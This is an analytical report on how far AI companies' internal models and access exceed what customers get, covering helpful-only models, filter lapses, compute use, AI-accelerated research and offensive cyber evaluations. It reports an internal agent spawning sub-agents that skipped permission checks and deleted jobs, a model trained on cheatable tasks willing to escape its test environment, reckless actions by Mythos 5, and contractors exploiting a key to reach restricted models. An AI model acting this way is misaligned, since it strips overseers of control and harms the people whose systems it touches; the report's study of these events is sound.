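These results prove that the unreleased models could do the work, but they are weaker evidence that released models could not. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents in parallel, and no customer had tried the same problem with Astra on that scale, so some of the difference may come from computing power rather than the model. Two experts working mostly with released models had also come surprisingly close. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had spent almost a year on related problems with Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, mainly using GPT-5.6 Sol. They had a breakthrough on 15 August, more than two weeks before OpenAI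 began. The internal system needed less than four days, but OpenAI had also heard that somebody had succeeded, which is valuable to know in research.

### What employees told Axios

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, makes the strongest but least exact claim about the size of the gap. It cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who say both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they have released and have struggled to make them safe enough to sell. They also say that many employees no longer believe such models can be released safely at all, and that the companies are debating whether to keep future ones in-house permanently.

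Two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and so many people at two competing companies would struggle to invent the same thing. The mathematical results support their account. The companies' replies also offer some support, since neither company disputed that stronger models exist. OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

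The account is good evidence that a substantial gap existed in late November 2026, but weak evidence of its size. The sources are anonymous, and people frightened by a model are more likely to call a reporter than people who find it slightly better than the last one. The claim "far more powerful" also comes with no number. In August the same outlet correctly wrote that Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, but the difference on the general index was about a month. The gap may be larger for the November models, given what they have done in mathematics, but nobody has published a general score for them, and Mills adds that they do not yet surpass people in virtually every field.

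### When the public had nearly the best

At other times, customers have hardly been behind at all. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had trained. Fable 5, which went on sale the same day, is the same model with more safeguards. Unless Anthropic had a better model that it did not count, any subscriber could use its most capable model that day, except in the fields the safeguards blocked. Six weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which it judged no more capable overall than Fable 5. Testing Opus 5 before its release therefore gave employees no general advantage over customers who already used Fable 5.

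These are Anthropic's statements about itself, and it has an obvious interest in telling customers that they are buying its best model. But the index scores and METR's finding of a moderate gap in August are consistent with them. The gap roughly follows a sawtooth pattern, shrinking when a release brings outsiders close to the internal best and growing again as the company trains its next model. How large it grows depends on whether that model is an ordinary improvement, like Opus 5, or a jump, like Mythos Preview.

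Buck, writing before Fable 5 came out, expected competition to keep shrinking the insiders' head start in the near term, unless a company pulled clearly ahead, for instance because its own models had begun to speed up its research. Such a company would be under less pressure to sell its best model and would have more reason to keep it for its own researchers. Lags would then lengthen while each month of lag became more valuable.

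## What can employees do with these models that customers cannot?

When Claude Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026, customers and Anthropic's staff had the same underlying model but could do different things with it. After a general release, a company can still run its model with fewer safeguards than customers get, use far more of it than most customers can afford, retrain it, and examine what happens inside it as it works.

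### Models that do not refuse

A base model, which has only been pretrained, hasn't learned to refuse requests or to follow instructions. Given a question, it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training normally teaches a model both to help and to refuse. To make a helpful-only model, the developer keeps the training to help and leaves out or weakens the training to refuse.

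For each model it sells, Anthropic also makes a version that refuses less, according to the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). It uses these versions mainly for testing. Testers measuring how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon need it to attempt the task, because a refusal reveals little about what a thief could get out of a stolen copy. Anthropic also has these versions play users with dangerous knowledge in automated tests of other models, which generates conversations that an ordinary model might decline to write. A developer presumably needs similar text to train its filters. Kwon and Casper write that companies often use helpful-only models in research and development, where refusals get in the way.

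In Anthropic's tests, the version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals almost never refused, even when instructed to. The rare exceptions involved suicide methods and the handling of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. This version was also slightly more likely to make things up, so an employee would have little reason to prefer it for ordinary office work.

Lifting the filters from a released model gives something different again, because the model keeps its training to refuse.

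| Version | Follows instructions well | Trained to refuse | Cybersecurity and biology filters | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | No | Not built in | Mainly staff |
| Helpful-only model | Yes | Little or not at all | Off for testing | Some staff and outside evaluators |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes | Lifted in some areas | Vetted partners |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | On | Any customer |

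People replying to *Model access for third-parties* recalled that OpenAI gave outside researchers the base version of GPT-4 quite freely. Most of those researchers had little use for it. Companies have been much less willing to share helpful-only models, which combine a finished assistant's skill with a base model's lack of refusals.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic says the filters that set Fable 5 apart from Mythos 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and frontier AI development. The company's own apps send flagged requests to the latest Opus model and notify the user. Developers using the programming interface (API) get a refusal unless they have arranged for another model to take over.

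At launch, Fable customers therefore had roughly Mythos 5's full ability on most work, but at best Opus 4.8's on flagged requests. The difference is large in hacking, where Mythos 5 is much better than Opus 4.8 at turning software flaws into working attacks.

One of Anthropic's biology exercises suggests how useful the full model can be. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a crop's defence against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the teams included specialists in plant disease. Using Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The sample was very small and the exercise did not compare Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8, so it can't show how much a Fable customer loses. But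 protecting crops is useful work, and it is close to the kind of advanced biology that Fable's filters restrict.

Anthropic has since narrowed the difference. By August, it was sending flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5, which it still considers less capable than Fable in biology. Fable 5.1, released in September, blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, though Anthropic says the new model's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

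### Blocked in ordinary work

Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned Fable's filters conservatively and they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Commenters on Nardo's post gave examples. A researcher at Forethought reported being blocked "reasonably often" in about five days of reviewing documents and thinking through strategy. Fable also blocked another commenter's question about whether the human brain is undertrained. A researcher at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrusted AI under control, wrote that cybersecurity safeguards had become a serious obstacle to its work, even on Opus 4.8.

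These few complaints come from people who work close to the forbidden subjects, so they don't show how often researchers in general get blocked. The complaints are consistent with Anthropic's low overall figure. Security researchers and biologists account for a small part of all use, so a filter could disrupt much of their work while barely changing that figure.

The filter on frontier AI development caused the most anger. The hidden downgrades had covered suspected copying and work such as building systems to train large models or designing AI chips. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic dropped the hidden downgrades after protests but kept the filter.

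Anthropic says it imposed the restrictions because Fable could speed up other developers whose safeguards might be worse than its own. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more unequal (post quoted in Fortune, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the restrictions didn't affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work. That may well be true, but Howard was objecting to the restrictions on the small remainder, which matters most to a competitor.

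### Who has less restricted versions

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many employees can use a helpful-only model. Anthropic said in February that it did not generally use such models for ordinary advice or in Claude Code, its programming tool. This suggests that regular users are mostly testers and safety researchers, who are probably a small part of the staff.

Many more employees may use ordinary models with fewer filters or less supervision than customers get. Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days, and customers cannot opt out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Its monitoring of staff was less complete. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded commentary on the company's disclosure, one monitor checked all the extended reasoning from common coding agents. Another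 checked a quarter of those agents' consequential actions, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model used tools.

In one case, an employee whose use was neither logged nor automatically monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this.

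Anthropic has published more about the outsiders it exempts from its biological-weapons filters. In February, these outsiders included up to 10,000 people at one life-sciences company, users of Anthropic's classified government service, and a few hundred others. The list omitted a much larger group because Anthropic did not yet know about it.

### The contractors without filters

From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off on every platform where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have recorded dangerous requests. Most of the contractors could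 hold open-ended conversations with a model. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even a relatively unskilled attacker.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found a handful that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

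The review is fairly good evidence that nobody openly planned a weapon on these platforms. It is weaker evidence about anyone who disguised their questions, because it relied on a model to recognise those questions. The evidence is weakest for the red-teaming conversations. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its vendors, but its staff read only 30 of about 378 of these conversations.

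Anthropic also considers real harm very unlikely because most of the conversations were short, and it expects an amateur would need weeks or months of help to build a weapon. That is reasonable, but the average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges over the eleven months, so someone could have spread a project over many short conversations. Switching off the filters did not make the models helpful-only, though, because any training to refuse that they had received was still in place.

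The company has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. It now thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely to exist, which thezvi considers the right lesson. The case also shows that a company's own count of who has privileged access can be wrong by tens of thousands of people.

A few contractors went further and exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, also without biological filters, when only selected organisations were supposed to have it. Anthropic closed this route the same day it received a tip from outside.

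### How much AI each employee can use

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Over 21 working days, those amounts come to more than $12,600 and $147,000 a month. A customer's $200 monthly plan costs about a sixtieth of the lower figure, and a $20 plan about a six-hundredth.

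The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. OpenAI valued its staff's use at the list prices that software developers pay and, as The Rundown AI points out, did not disclose what running the models costs the company. A heavy subscriber may also get more than $200 worth of use at those prices. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or maintain equipment, so the median for people who do research could be higher or lower.

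Still, few customers could match this level of use. A bank could pay $12,600 a month for each of its best programmers if it saw a good return, but most university laboratories could not. Unlike a filter, this barrier can be overcome with money, as long as the AI company has computing capacity to sell. Nardo expects that philanthropists could cover the cost for outside safety researchers if AI companies charged no markup.

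Usage also varies more than tenfold among OpenAI employees. Fortune (2026) attributes this to a few people who are comfortable running many agents at once, while most use them more hesitantly. A large budget evidently doesn't turn every employee into a heavy user, and how much this spending speeds up research is a separate question.

### Changing the model and looking inside it

Customers type a request and get an answer. Staff with the right permissions can also change a model's standing instructions and behavioural guidelines, connect it to internal tools, or let it start training runs, as Kwon and Casper describe. A company that has the weights can also fine-tune the model, training it further on chosen examples. Anthropic offers some fine-tuning to customers, but it filters their data for harmful material and checks that the resulting model still behaves safely.

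Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that an ordinary customer could not have run. The company trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its own training tasks, all flawed in ways that let a model cheat. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. An outsider could try something similar on a model with downloadable weights, but would not have Anthropic's model or its training tasks.

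Employees with access to a model's internals can read, and sometimes alter, the numbers that pass through it as it works. Anthropic used such methods on Mythos 5 and found signs that the model recognised some of its reckless actions as wrong while carrying them out. Customers cannot check this, and Anthropic shows them only a summary of the model's written reasoning. A smaller model also paraphrases many of the remarks Fable 5 makes between steps of a task. This is meant to stop competitors from training on the text, but it also makes the model harder for outsiders to study.

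According to one reply to Nardo, access for studying AI itself is about as important as access for using AI to get work done. A biologist who wants help with an experiment hardly needs to see a model's internals, but someone checking a company's claims about its model's motives probably does.

### Limits on staff and exemptions for outsiders

Employees also face limits, which tightened in 2026. In August, OpenAI confined GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments because of the same concern about hacking that had slowed its release. In the following week, computing power for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and researchers moved much of their work to other models. Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents and began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Governments can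 restrict employees too. The export controls of 12 June also covered Anthropic's many foreign employees, according to Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*.

Vetted outsiders can sometimes get safeguards lifted. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let METR test a version without the usual restrictions, and Anthropic gives some evaluators models that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Both companies let security organisations apply for looser cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic has a similar trusted-access programme for biology.

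Such exemptions are hard to count because evaluators cannot always disclose what access they have. They also don't cover every field. Researchers replying to Nardo knew of no programme that let outsiders apply to have the filters on AI development lifted. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did not have access to Fable without those filters.

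## Does using unreleased models inside a company widen its lead?

Using unreleased models inside a company probably widens its lead, though nobody has measured by how much. AI has made research at the leading companies faster, but only some of that speedup comes from models that outsiders lack. Customers can buy the previous model, and the closest rivals have unreleased models of their own.

The argument that the lead will widen rests on a feedback loop. A company uses a better model for AI research before anyone else has it, which speeds up the research and brings the next model sooner. By the time outsiders get the first model, the company's staff may already be using the second. In the newsletter essay *Living One Model Ahead*, Liberty (2026) argues that the outcome depends on whether a private lead compounds faster than it spreads. If it does, a general release never eliminates the company's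 lead.

A company's models can also speed up its research by improving its chips and the code that runs on them. OpenAI has said publicly that its models helped design its Jalapeño chip, and that Codex running on GPT-6 Astra then wrote code for it. On selected parts of a language model, that code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions written by human experts. Faster code lets a company run more experiments on the same machines.

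### The same three months, worth more each time

Nardo gives an example in *Model access for third-parties*, using figures from the AI Futures model, which forecasts how AI will automate its own development. In the example, outsiders always have the model that insiders had three months earlier, and "uplift" refers only to software research and development.

| Date | Stage of AI in the forecast | Insiders' uplift | Outsiders' uplift | Ratio |
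|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | Automates coding | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 |
| February 2029 | Beats top human experts | 84 | 9 | 9.3 |
| May 2029 | Superintelligence | 1,700 | 84 | 20.2 |

The outsiders' uplift of 84 in the last row is the uplift insiders had three months earlier. With a six-month lag, outsiders in May 2029 would have an uplift of only 9, and the ratio would be about 189.

The ratio rises only because uplift in the forecast grows faster than exponentially. If growth were exponential, with U(T) = U₀e^(kT), the ratio for a lag of δ would stay at e^(kδ) whatever the date. For example, if uplift kept growing by a factor of 1.4 every three months, as in the first row, then eleven months later, in May 2029, insiders would have an uplift of 2.8 × 1.4^(11/3) ≈ 9.6 and outsiders 6.9, a ratio of 1.4 instead of 20.

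So the alarming part of the table depends on the forecast. Nardo also expects the table to overstate the gap for safety researchers and similar outsiders, because AI helps with much of their work less than it helps with software. In a simpler model based on AI Futures, which Thomas Kwa describes in METR's *Notes*, AI research isn't 99% automated until about 2032.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) disputes such forecasts with data from inside the companies. It compares estimates of the longest task AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a person would need. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave lengths 33 times those OpenAI found in its own research work, and 41 times Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario, an earlier forecast by the group behind AI Futures, was too high by factors of more than 100. Naam adds that OpenAI's real figure grew much more slowly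 between June and October than these forecasts implied. These findings cast serious doubt on the dates in Nardo's table, although agents that handle only short tasks can still speed up a company's research considerably.

### What OpenAI counted

In September OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total had been below the humans'. The figure counts running time, though Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, took it to mean more than three days of research output per human day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that it equals 24.8 hours of agent work for each eight-hour human day, including the hours of agents that run in parallel and of any further agents they start. Six hours spent on a hopeless approach count as much as six hours spent on a good one.

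Success rates are more informative. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge tasks with a clear outcome, and success generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. The company's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, so agents don't explain all of the increase. Daily work has clearly changed, since one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers after attendance fell. These experiment counts don't show how much sooner the next model will arrive, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind them.

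### Four times the productivity, less than twice the speed

Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and the company reported an eightfold rise in the lines of code they merged. But in April Anthropic attributed the model's unusual gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It judged that AI was not yet compressing two years of progress into one, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. In August it said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

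Both figures can be true, because the first measures a person's work and the second measures how quickly models improve. A researcher who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for the computing cluster. If waiting takes up half the time between an idea and a result, quadrupling the speed of the other half makes the whole process only 1.6 times as fast. People also use the models for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as an extra chart or a tidier codebase, which adds to their output but may do little to improve the next model.

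The fourfold figure is also uncertain. METR (2026) notes that it is self-reported, that METR's own work found roughly a doubling, and that both sources urge great caution. Kwa argues from standard economic assumptions that if researchers produce eight times as much code, coding agents alone give each of them a more than twofold uplift. In a small Anthropic survey, four of 18 people thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months' work on the software around it.

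Anthropic expressed more doubt in the unpublished version of its August statement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

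### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

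METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

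Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace, but not once the internal models are included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI does most of the work.) Well-informed outsiders had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

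There are two reasons for caution. First, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Second, something other than AI assistance might explain the trend. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still running in November 2026, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have been the cause. The usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for solving problems. Anthropic's pace of improvement doubled in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks why this shouldn't be the same improvement arriving later. METR accepts that factors besides AI probably played a part in late 2025, but thinks AI matters more now.

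Even if METR is right, only part of a doubling in speed would be a private advantage. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI adds 0.8 and everything else adds 0.2. A rival with the same other improvements but no help from AI would move at 1.2. Over the 105-day lag for Mythos-class models, or 3.45 months, Anthropic would pull ahead by 0.8 × 3.45 ≈ 2.8 months of progress at the old pace.

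No serious rival is in that position. Suppose the previous model, which anyone can buy, provides three-quarters of the help. The rival then moves at 1.8, and Anthropic pulls ahead by 0.2 × 3.45 ≈ 0.7 months, or about three weeks. The three-quarters is a guess, because Anthropic hasn't published how much faster its research goes with an internal model than with the best one on sale.

The internal models on METR's chart were not far ahead of public ones. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) compares two of them with public models of the same date and finds gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year.

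### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

In November OpenAI published a measurement closer to the raw quality of its models, called pretraining loss or log-perplexity. It measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each fragment of text that came next. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

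OpenAI reported the loss on a fixed sample of its own code for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR and found a sharp bend in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

Research did not become seven times as fast. For one thing, the old rate was measured by loss, which missed most of the progress before 2026, so comparing against it exaggerates the change since. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while the finished models became far better. The gains came from training after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about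 the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation for the bend: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and put spare computing power to use. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described the model of around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. gw presents this account as the default explanation, not as established fact. I find no published evidence that rules it out.

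Capability indexes do not show the same bend for OpenAI. METR researchers hypothesized in December that models may differ in how well they use extra output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Time should help separate the explanations, because gains from catching up on a backlog eventually run out, whereas a feedback loop should keep loss falling quickly. OpenAI's chart includes an unreleased model with a clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2, so if there was a backlog, it had not run out by November.

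### "Our biggest competitive advantage"

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, wrote in a 5 September post on X, which Liberty reproduces, that the model Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn’t generally available". He added that productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI had moved some plans forward by six months and would ship them at its DevDay conference instead of in mid-2027.

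Sottiaux had a commercial reason to say how much Astra had helped OpenAI. Customers had started getting the model two days earlier, and his account was good advertising for both Astra and Codex. He did not name the plans or explain how much of the change came from Astra rather than from extra staff or a smaller list of features.

The claim could be true, though. OpenAI was running experiments on Astra-class models by 20 July. If work on these plans began around then, finishing in five or six months instead of eleven or twelve would mean working about twice as fast. But the plans were apparently for products, and shipping products early helps OpenAI compete without necessarily bringing the next model closer.

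### Waiting for machines

Computing power is the most obvious limit on the loop. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, contrasts the doubling of progress at Anthropic with informal staff reports of a twelvefold gain in productivity. Engineers can now prepare experiments in hours instead of days, but each experiment still needs time on a cluster, so the bottleneck shifts from staff time to computing time.

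Within a week of OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra, other models were using about 85% of the computing power freed from Astra-class work. This suggests that OpenAI's researchers have plenty of experiments to run.

According to Globaia's summary, METR nevertheless saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. METR's view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and it may have missed some. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's past acceleration.

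A subtler limit is that some ideas greatly improve efficiency only in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Some apparent progress in algorithms therefore comes from growth in computing power, and would slow if that growth stopped. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, which is too short a time for computing power to grow much.

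### Rivals with loops of their own

A rival that starts using its own unreleased models to speed up development a little later than the leader falls further behind in capability, but not in time. Suppose two companies each gain one point of capability a month, and the leader is three points, or three months, ahead. The leader doubles its speed in January and the follower does so in April. By April the lead has grown to six points, and it stays there. Both companies now gain two points a month, so six points is still a three-month lead.

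On nostalgebraist's reading, OpenAI sped up first and took the lead, and then Anthropic sped up and overtook it. This recent history doesn't look like a runaway lead. However, agents did little research while OpenAI was ahead, so that period is weak evidence of how a lead will change once agents do most of the research. Both companies' base models are still improving. Kaplan (2026) responded to OpenAI's disclosure by publishing Anthropic's own falling loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

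Companies further behind have a harder time. Meta reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude, which gives it access to Anthropic's latest public model but not the next one. Liberty argues that such a company may keep falling behind if its own unreleased models are not good enough to make up the difference. It could still compensate by using the models it has more effectively, since a slightly weaker model built into all of a company's work may be more useful than a stronger one that staff hardly use.

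## What power does secret offensive cyber capability give a developer?

The ability to break into computers gives a company an advantage over anyone who depends on them, including governments, while faster research gives it an advantage over its competitors. The argument for insider power therefore looks strongest in hacking, which is also the field with the most published evidence.

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and an exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw. A zero-day exposes every machine running the software until the makers write a fix, or patch, and users install it. Someone with a large stock of zero-days could enter other people's systems, watch what happens there or shut them down. A less conspicuous option, which need not break any law, is to choose whom to warn about the flaws and in what order.

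### What Mythos Preview found

In the weeks before announcing Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, Anthropic used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It also describes a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times. The maintainers had patched both flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

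Many of Anthropic's partners had already been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, so Anthropic did not have this ability to itself for the full six weeks between first internal use and the announcement.

The first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By the model's own estimate, it had found 23,019 flaws there, 6,202 of them high or critical. People checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be both real and of high or critical severity.

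*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an outside audit, suggests that Claude overrates the severity of the flaws it finds. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, only one of five reported flaws was confirmed. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability data, but still considers AI very valuable for finding flaws. The findings are mostly real, then, but the raw count greatly overstates how many would be useful to an attacker.

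### Attacking a whole network

An attacker usually has to chain dozens of steps to take over an organisation's network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well frontier models can do this on simulated networks called cyber ranges.

AISI's first results for Mythos Preview, published in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, largely supported Anthropic's claims about the model. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

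A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better on that range and also completed a second one (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The public had neither version. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI had estimated in February that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that pace.

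On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. AISI planted a weak route in its earlier ranges for models to find, but did not plant one in Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

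| Range | Model | Successful runs | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April | None | Not given |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable |
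| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real target. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the network was small, had no cloud services or real users, lacked some standard Windows protections and ran software last updated before September.

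Having no internet access also held the models back, as did the small network, which offered fewer ways in. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks that larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve them.

The disabled safeguards hardly weaken the results as evidence of what insiders could do. OpenAI reports that the released GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, but a developer can run its own model without those safeguards, as AISI did. The absence of defenders is a much more important limitation. A company that attacked a bank or a ministry would face people trying to detect and remove it, and Zero Energy did not test whether the models could cope with that.

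The results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on its scale. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. But GPT-6 Astra failed many of the challenges on real software and hardware in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none at the highest difficulty level.

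### Project Glasswing

Anthropic named eleven launch partners for Project Glasswing. Most were large technology or security companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Apple and CrowdStrike, but they also included a bank, JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access.

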